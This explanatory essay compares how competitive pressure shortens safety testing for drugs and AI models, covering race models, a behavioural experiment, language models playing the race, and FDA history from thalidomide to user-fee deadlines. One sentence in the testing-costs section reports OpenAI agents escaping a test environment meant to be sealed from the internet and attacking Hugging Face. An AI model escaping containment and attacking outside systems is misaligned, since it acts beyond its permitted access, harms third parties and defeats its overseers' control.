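# Competitive pressure and release before safety testing is complete, in drugs and in AI

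## What a firm gains by releasing first, and what testing costs it

Drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models both test their products for safety before selling them, and both forgo sales while they test. A firm that releases before its rivals may gain extra revenue, market share or standing. Economists call this first-mover advantage. If the firm releases a product with a fault that more testing would have caught, much of the harm falls on patients, users and bystanders. The firm therefore has a reason to test less than the people at risk would want. How strong that reason is depends on how much money is at stake and who can make the firm wait.

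### How drugs and AI models reach the market

Work on a new drug begins in the laboratory, where researchers look for toxic effects in cells and animals. Trials in people follow, usually in three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 100 volunteers and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and common side effects. Phase 3 typically takes one to four years and enrols 300 to 3,000 patients, many of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment for comparison. The company then sends its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, whose staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

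Monitoring continues after sales begin, because even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of patients). Among two million people taking the drug, that rate would mean 2,000 cases.

AI developers have borrowed parts of this sequence but not its fixed order. After training a model, the developer runs capability evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. It also carries out red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Some developers invite outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or the UK government's AI Security Institute, to run their own tests. The developer compares the results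 with its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and reports them in a document that most firms call a system card. Several of these steps can run at once, sometimes on versions of the model that are still changing. After release, the developer watches for misuse. Unlike a drug company, which cannot recall a pill that a patient has swallowed, the developer can alter or withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers.

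Drugs and AI differ most in who can stop a release. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the agency can also halt a trial under way. AI developers do not need a US agency's approval to release a model. Their managers decide, and an outside evaluator can advise against a launch but cannot block it.

Much therefore depends on how the developer governs itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself as a public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI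 newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this arrangement amounts to a safety brake, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust and because the trust looks to him like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

### What being first is worth to a drug company

A patent gives a drug company the sole right to sell its drug for a limited time, and much of that time passes before the first sale. A US patent runs for 20 years from the date of the application, and companies usually apply before they begin trials in people. Since 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act has let a company recover half the time it spent on trials and all the time the FDA spent on review, up to five years in total, provided that no more than 14 years of protection remain after approval.

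Suppose a company starts trials two years after applying for its patent, with the patent already granted. If the trials take seven years and the review takes one, ten years of protection remain at approval, and the Act adds four to reach the limit of 14. If the trials take nine years, eight years remain and the Act adds its maximum of five, making 13. The two extra years of testing shorten the company's protected sales by one year and delay all its income from the drug by two years, during which a rival may enter the market.

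Estimates of the cost of delay vary widely from drug to drug. *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2024) puts the average at roughly $500,000 a day in lost sales, or about $15 million a month. A drug with sales of $10 billion a year brings in more than $800 million a month. Because the patent's expiry date hardly moves, a company that launches a month late loses a month of sales near their peak, just before the patent expires, rather than the slow first weeks after launch.

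Launching before rivals, as distinct from launching early, brings a more modest advantage than the industry's urgency suggests. *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* (Cha and Yu, 2014), a McKinsey analysis of several hundred drug launches, found that the first drug in a class had an advantage averaging about six percentage points of market share. *What matters most in commercial success* (Schulze and Ringel, 2013) concluded that medical quality counted for more than order of entry. The standard example is the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which was the fifth statin on the US market and arrived about nine years after the first. It lowered cholesterol more than its predecessors did at usual doses, and it became the best-selling drug in the world. Firms still have an incentive to hurry, and order of entry matters most to those with the least to offer patients, because a company whose drug is no better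 than its rival's cannot count on quality to win back the market.

### What being first is worth to an AI developer

An AI developer has no patent-like period in which it alone may sell a capable model, so its lead lasts only until a rival releases something better. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. A developer also competes with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for free. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Edwards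 estimate that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

Even a short test can use up much of a seven-week lead. If a developer spends four more weeks on testing and its rival's launch date stays the same, a model that would have led for seven weeks leads for three. But the same count also suggests that firms routinely lose the lead and recover, so a developer that falls behind in March may well be ahead again by summer.

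Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence so far on whether a place at the top of an index brings in money. More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter covered came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and the company says each new version of Claude has raised sales. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the company also tells investors its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models.

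The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When Anthropic replaces an old model, existing customers move to the new one, and their spending counts as revenue from a new model even if they would have kept paying for the old one. The figure therefore shows how fast the product line turns over, but not how many customers would have left if the new model had come a month later. The statement about success is a warning rather than a measurement, since it comes from a list of risk factors, which companies write partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

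Anthropic's revenue still gives a rough upper limit on the cost of delaying a model by a month. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) reports from the amended filing that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, or from an average of about $3.9 billion a month to about $5.7 billion. If the company's growth had run a month behind, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.8 billion lower, or roughly a tenth. This estimate attributes all the growth to new models, but some of it must have come from new customers and new uses that would have arrived anyway. The cost of delaying one model by a month is probably well below $1.8 billion, unless the customers who went elsewhere in the meantime stayed there.

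Some evidence suggests that buyers respond to relative quality within months. Anthropic's growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to a little over 45 per cent in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also mentions a dispute over data retention and claims of a summer lull, and the quarterly totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

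Price data support the same conclusion. Morningstar, an investment research company cited by TechCentral.ie, calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026. A developer can charge a premium only while its model does something cheaper models can't. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. As with Lipitor, customers there paid for the better product, whether or not it came first.

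An AI developer can also use its current model to build the next one, an advantage with no close counterpart in drugs. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026. But a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, so a longer wait before release need not slow work on the next model.

### What testing costs

The direct costs of testing are mostly bearable. Smith, DiMasi and Getz put the daily cost of running a phase 2 or phase 3 trial at about $40,000, less than a tenth of their estimate of daily lost sales. AI testing needs specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, as well as computing power that the developer could otherwise use to train another model or serve customers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to train competitive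 models or serve customers adequately if it allocates its computing power poorly across these uses. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and much of that falls due whether or not it has a new model on sale.

Testing also requires secure systems, which take engineers and time to build, and the tests can do damage themselves if a developer builds those systems badly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had mistakenly left an internet connection open in their own tests.

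Time is the part of testing that money does least to reduce. A drug company can enrol more patients to detect rarer side effects, but it has to wait two years to learn what a drug does after two years of use. AI developers can shorten some tests by spreading thousands of automated tasks across more machines and finishing in a day. But human red-teamers need time to learn how a model behaves, and if they find a fault, the developer has to correct it and test again. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that using AI in its own research may cause capabilities to "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

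### Skipping a test, shortening it, and releasing before the result

Critics of a hurried launch often say that the firm "cut corners" on safety, a phrase that covers three different decisions.

A firm may skip a test entirely. A drug company might choose not to study a drug's effect on the heart, or an AI developer might release a new version of a model without repeating the red-teaming it did on the last one. Nobody then learns what the test would have shown, unless harm appears once the product is in use.

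A shortened test still provides some evidence, and how much is lost depends on which faults take time to appear. Halving the number of patients in a trial doubles the rate of harm that can go undetected when the trial finds none. A trial half as long can miss a slow-acting harm completely, however many patients take part. In AI, the testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the date results are due. A window of one week may be enough to run a standard set of questions but far too short to search for unusual attacks.

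When a firm releases a product before a test is finished, the full test still goes ahead, but people are already using the product. Regulators sometimes allow this. The FDA, for example, grants some drugs accelerated approval based on an indirect measure of benefit and requires a further trial. The test keeps its scientific value, but its results protect only later users. That protection depends largely on whether the firm finishes the test once a bad result could reduce its sales, and on how easily the product can be withdrawn. In AI, a developer can limit the number of people exposed during testing through a staged release, which gives a few selected users access to a model before the public.

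### When waiting pays, and when it does harm

A firm can gain by releasing a product even when the public would benefit from more testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that another month of testing would cost a firm $15 million in lost sales and has a one in 100 chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do $10 billion of harm. The extra month would prevent $100 million of expected harm. But if the firm would pay for only a tenth of that harm, testing would save it an expected $10 million, which is less than it would lose in sales, so it releases.

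Lawsuits and damage to its reputation make a firm pay for more of the harm it causes, which can make the extra month worth its cost. When a regulator requires the same trial from every company, a firm that runs the trial doesn't lose ground to a rival that skips it, because the rival isn't allowed to sell. AI developers have no such assurance. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic warns investors that its own precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't accept such limits.

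Customers can push a company toward more caution or less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes what the two companies did at the start of September 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares. Following complaints about refusals, Anthropic released versions of its models whose safeguards interrupted medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions of its Astra model for trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might disrupt legitimate work. Fewer interruptions don't necessarily make a model less safe, if the earlier safeguards were stopping harmless questions. But buyers may never notice a risk to other people, whereas they see a refusal immediately.

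Delaying a release can also harm people. If a drug would prevent 12,000 deaths a year, then during each month of further testing 1,000 people die whom it would have saved, and they are harder to identify than the patients a bad drug injures. Similarly, an AI model that finds flaws in software can help defenders only once they have it. How much harm a delay does depends on what people can use in the meantime. Patients lose most when no other treatment exists. The pressure on a company to hurry is greatest when a rival is about to launch a similar drug, because the slower company can lose a great deal. Patients may lose very little from a delay in that case, since they can take the rival's drug instead.

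## Models and experiments on racing with safety at stake

If no regulator requires every firm to run the same tests, how much a firm loses by testing depends on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain why firms may all skip testing even when they would all rather do it.

### A worked example with two firms

In this example with invented figures, two firms are developing similar products, and each must decide whether to finish its safety tests or skip them without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, they release together and each earns 70. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns 100, while the other earns 40. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a serious failure from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. A failure costs the firm 50 and outsiders 400.

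A firm that tests therefore expects to lose 1 to failures (2 per cent of 50), and a firm that skips expects to lose 5. Subtracting these losses gives each firm's expected profit:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 69 (rival 69) | 39 (rival 95) |
| **Firm skips** | 95 (rival 39) | 65 (rival 65) |

The firm expects to earn 26 more by skipping safety testing, whatever its rival does. It expects 95 rather than 69 if the rival tests, and 65 rather than 39 if the rival skips testing. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both skip testing and expect 65 each, although each would expect 69 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

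Outsiders have far more at stake than the firms. They expect to lose 16 if both firms test and 80 if both skip testing. An agreement to test would be worth 4 to each firm and 64 to outsiders, but either firm could gain 26 by breaking it. Rivals sometimes try to make such agreements, as COVID-19 vaccine makers did in 2020.

In the table, skipping moves a firm from a tie to first place (100 instead of 70) or from second place to a tie (70 instead of 40), so it gains 30 either way. Skipping also adds eight percentage points to the chance of a failure in which the firm loses 50, an expected loss of 4. Skipping benefits a firm when the gain from being first rather than tied exceeds the added failure risk multiplied by the firm's own loss, regardless of the 400 that outsiders lose.

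If the firm had to bear the whole loss of 450, the added risk would cost it 36, more than the 30 it gains. The firm would then do better by 6 if it tested, whatever its rival did. Liability law could shift the loss onto the firm, but in this example the firm would have to bear 375 of the 450 for testing just to break even. Reducing the gain from being first would also work. If buyers cared mainly about quality, as they did with Lipitor, and that gain fell below 4, both firms would test even with their original share of the loss.

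### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Real firms can also reduce testing rather than skip it, and they often have more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in a model where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

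Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × e. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* equally matched teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(e*n*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. This is another form of the rule from the two-firm example, since the team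 again weighs a better place in the race against an added risk to itself.

In this model, adding teams makes the outcome more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less often from its own lack of care, while cutting safety still improves its chances by the same amount. A higher μ makes the outcome safer because skill then has more effect on who wins, and cutting precautions has less.

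Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Setting μ at 2 and enmity at 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when cutting precautions would be worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can see that it will win only by taking chances. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Teams with no information about capabilities can't adjust their safety level to a close race.

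Both effects have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, the formulas give a 2.1 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. When enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

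Today's AI race is close and public, since anyone can test a released AI system and compare the scores. In the model, such a race is dangerous. Developers shouldn't necessarily hide their progress, though, because secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement, as Armstrong and his co-authors point out. They also suggest reducing enmity directly by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

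The percentages in the table are no guide to actual risk. They depend on the assumptions that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that the race ends permanently when one team wins. AI developers often regain a lost lead, so they have less reason to risk everything on one release than teams in such a race.

### When regulation helps and when it hinders

Armstrong and his co-authors treat the race as a single decision, while *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which firms can earn money along the way and copy whichever strategy is doing well. A firm that follows safety precautions pays for them in each round. A firm that ignores them saves that money and moves faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. A monitor may also catch the unsafe firm, which then earns nothing in that round.

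Suppose that unsafe firms move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, and that the final prize is so large and so near that other income hardly matters. Let 1 be what each of two safe firms earns per round when they finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe firms finish sooner and earn 1.5 each per round if they avoid a setback. An unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3 per round if it avoids a setback, and the safe firm gets nothing.

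A 60 per cent risk of a setback reduces an unsafe firm's average earnings to 0.6 against an unsafe rival and 1.2 against a safe one. A safe firm earns 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Two safe firms therefore do better than two unsafe ones, but each firm earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. As a result, firms that copy success drift towards unsafe development. Regulation that makes both firms take precautions leaves both better off.

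Han and colleagues find that this conflict exists only when the setback risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent, given the same difference in speed. Above that range, firms choose safety on their own, and a safety rule changes little. Below it, two unsafe firms earn more on average than two safe ones, so a rule that slows them reduces their combined earnings. The general boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is an unsafe firm's speed divided by a safe firm's.

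When the final prize is far away, income from each round matters more and firms tend to behave safely. Han and his co-authors find that firms can then be too cautious. At some fairly low levels of risk, they would earn more if they all moved faster, and strict monitoring slows them down. But when the prize is close and more than two firms are racing, safety rules help over a wider range of risks, because one unsafe firm is enough to win the race and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

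The finding that regulation can hinder depends on whose welfare the model includes. Han and his co-authors measure the average payoff of the racing firms. In the two-firm example above, the firms' own losses were a ninth of the total harm from a failure, so this kind of measure would leave out the other eight ninths. Including the harm to users and bystanders would lower the risk at which safe development becomes better overall, and so widen the range in which regulation helps.

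How often firms develop AI unsafely in these models also depends on which firms compete with each other. In *To regulate or not*, every firm is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks in which a few firms compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common in their simulations, and there was less need for regulation. When every firm in the network had the same number of rivals, the results were almost the same as without a network. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator might influence a whole industry by concentrating on its best-connected firms.

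### How people play the race

These models derive behaviour from assumed payoffs, and people may not respond to those payoffs as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with paid volunteers recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and they analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs.

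In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

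The best choice depended heavily on the other player. Under the 60 per cent cap, a player who always chose Safe could expect 59 points against a rival who did the same, but only about 5 against one who always chose Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe could expect about 49 points against the Safe rival and 27 against the Unsafe one. Of these two strategies, the better one was whichever the rival used. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could also choose Unsafe just once and win the whole prize by half a step, at little risk.

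The researchers had registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, and they expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of coin-flip bets, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and their choice of bet barely predicted how they raced.

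The figure was 64 per cent under the 10 per cent cap, which suggests that people do respond when the risk is very low. But this evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, they could no longer distinguish the difference from chance.

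They then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The link was weaker, and just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs in how often they played Unsafe overall. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players took risks throughout.

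The effect of a player's position in the race is less clear than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than one who was level. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were instead somewhat more likely to choose it again. This may be because frequent Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to take risks from the start. The link between falling behind and taking risks was also only narrowly statistically significant, and only when the researchers accounted for first-round choices.

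Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of players who imitate successful strategies and fitted it to these results. It reproduced the general pattern, but only when the players' choices were very random. When the model's players followed their payoffs closely, it predicted almost no Unsafe play under the 90 per cent cap, where real people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

Researchers can use a game like this to test how people respond to incentives while holding everything else constant. The results offer some evidence that people match a rival's risky choices even when the prize is £2 and they will never meet the rival. They can't show how often a company would do the same, because managers have months to decide, lawyers and engineers to consult, and a reputation to protect. Larger sums could make managers more or less cautious, since both the prize for being first and the loss from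 a failure would grow.

The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group playing without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the two firms in the worked example skip testing because most of the harm falls on others. Participants also saw each of their rival's choices immediately. A firm usually sees when a rival launches a product, but it may never learn which tests the rival skipped.

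### Language models as players

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models played the two-player race instead of people, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models that chose Unsafe least often were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 per cent of the time) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

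Players with similar averages could play quite differently. The researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of moves. People's races included all 11, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two. It chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10 per cent cap and almost never under the 90 per cent cap, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. GPT-5-nano hardly changed its behaviour from one cap to another.

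A model's score in this game is a poor measure of how cautious it would be elsewhere. Pham and colleagues raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points by changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Some models may not be able to follow the game. On the researchers' comprehension test, another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

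Theory predicts that more rivals mean more danger, and the team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83 and 87 per cent of the time in all three group sizes. These results neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk cap and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

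## Deadlines at the US drug regulator, from thalidomide to the 2025 priority vouchers

A drug company that wants to beat a rival to the US market can't skip its trials, but it can gain time afterwards if FDA staff review the results faster. Companies have long pressed for limits on how long that review may take. Since 1938 reviewers have worked under several deadlines of different lengths, and the consequences of missing a deadline have mattered at least as much as its length.

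### Thalidomide and approval by default

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but didn't need the agency's explicit approval to sell it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. The agency could extend the period to 180 days, or refuse the application if it had grounds. If a reviewer was too busy to finish, or had doubts but no proof, the drug could go on sale.

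In September 1960 the US company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide as a sedative under the name Kevadon. A West German company, Chemie Grünenthal, had sold the drug without prescription since 1957, and people in many countries were taking it. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work at the FDA a month earlier. Richardson-Merrell expected a quick review, and Kelsey later recalled that the company wanted to launch by Christmas, when sedatives sold well.

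Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence was thin. The animal studies had been too short, many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to results, and the company knew little about how the body absorbed the drug. Thalidomide also failed to make laboratory animals sleepy, which suggested that they processed it differently from people. None of this proved that the drug was dangerous. But the 60 days began only when the company filed a complete application, so in November, just before they expired, Kelsey wrote to the company that its application was incomplete. When the company sent more data, a new 60-day period began, and she could again ask for what was missing. She kept the drug off the market this way for more than a year.

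Richardson-Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, telephoned Kelsey, visited her and appealed to her superiors. The company contacted the agency about 50 times, according to histories of the case. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb hands and feet after months on thalidomide. She concluded that the company had known of such cases without telling her. When she put this in writing in May, Murray complained that her letter was libellous.

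Kelsey also asked whether a drug that damaged adult nerves could harm a foetus. During wartime research on malaria drugs, she had seen that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine as adult rabbits could. The company had little evidence with which to answer her. A Cincinnati obstetrician, Ray Nulsen, published a favourable paper in June 1961 about women who had taken thalidomide in the last three months of pregnancy. But the drug damages limbs roughly three to five weeks after conception, so a study of late pregnancy could not have detected this harm. Nulsen later testified that the company's medical research director had written the paper.

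In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to a wave of severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it within days. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

Kevadon had reached American patients anyway. The 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use without telling the FDA who received them, and doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Richardson-Merrell's sales staff recruited more than 1,200 doctors, who gave some 2.5 million tablets to about 20,000 people. The company told its staff that doctors need not report their results, and many doctors kept no record of who had taken the tablets. The FDA confirmed 17 affected births in the United States, including some to women who had obtained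 the drug abroad. Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the true number was higher. The programme, which the company called research, exposed patients to the drug's risks while producing little of the evidence that would justify a trial.

Canada shows roughly what Kelsey prevented. The same company sold Kevadon there from April 1961 until March 1962, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with injuries from thalidomide. The United States had about nine times as many births a year, so selling the drug there over the same months might have injured 900 or more children, if doctors had prescribed it as often.

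Kelsey first held up the application because the file was incomplete. She had no evidence of birth defects at that point, but the delay allowed time for evidence to arrive from other countries. Waiting did little harm to American patients in this case, since they could take other sedatives.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill to regulate it was in trouble until the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a stronger version that October. The new law ended approval by default, so a company had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, however long that took. The company also had to show through controlled trials that the drug was effective as well as safe. Doctors testing a drug generally had to obtain patients' consent, and companies had to notify the FDA before they began trials in people.

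### What slow review cost patients

The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. A reviewer who approved a harmful drug could expect hearings and press coverage, while few people would notice if a good drug arrived two years late. Reviews grew longer, and the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated that applications submitted in 1987 took an average of 33 months to be approved.

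Critics called the resulting delay the "drug lag", because patients in Europe often received new medicines years before Americans did. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year fell by more than half after 1962, and he blamed the law. Others replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that other countries also had fewer new drugs in these years, and that many of the missing drugs would have done little for patients.

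The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularized the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But by the mid-1970s, British doctors had found that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs proved as useful as Wardell had hoped, so American patients lost by waiting, but the wait also spared them practolol's side effects.

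AIDS made the harm caused by slow drug approval much more visible. Patients who expected to die within a year or two had little reason to fear side effects that might take five years to appear. In October 1988 more than 1,000 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to treatments. Drug companies also wanted faster reviews, partly for profit, and the agency said it lacked the staff to provide them.

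### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a drug, and annual fees for drugs already on the market. The FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and in return commits to meeting review deadlines. The application fee was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Smith, DiMasi and Getz estimate that each day of delay costs a company an average of $500,000 in sales. At that rate, launching a drug ten days earlier would bring in enough sales to cover the fee.

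The FDA originally aimed to decide on 90 per cent of applications within six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatment, and within 12 months for the rest. The 1997 renewal of the law cut the 12 months to ten. Since 2012 the period for most entirely new drugs has begun only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so their reviews take about eight months in total for priority drugs and 12 for the rest.

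To meet a deadline, the FDA must approve the drug or send the company a letter explaining why it can't yet do so. If the agency is late, the drug stays off the market, and the company gets neither a refund nor an automatic approval. The pressure on the agency comes mainly from its budget. The fees companies pay now provide roughly two-thirds of the money for reviewing drugs, and Congress has to renew them every five years, after the FDA negotiates new terms with the industry. If the FDA often missed its deadlines, it would risk losing staff. A single company can't withhold its fee to punish a rejection, but the industry as a whole has a say in the timetable for reviewing its products.

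Reviews became faster, but not only because of the fees. The General Accounting Office found that average approval times had already fallen to 19 months for applications submitted in 1992, before most of the new reviewers had started work.

### Whether approvals just before a deadline are less safe

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the medical researchers Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, was the first prominent study to link the deadlines to particular approvals. It found that after 1992, FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being forced off the market by safety problems and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the strongest safety warning on a US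 drug label.

If 2 per cent of other drugs left the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of drugs approved just before a deadline also left for those reasons. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which on the same assumption corresponds to a range from under 3 per cent to 36 per cent. The interval is wide because the FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year and few of them leave the market for safety reasons.

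With so few cases, a handful of mistakes in the data could change the result. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues argued in a letter to the same journal later in 2008 that the study contained such mistakes, and that the agency's records did not support the study's conclusions about safety. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data, reran the analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems.

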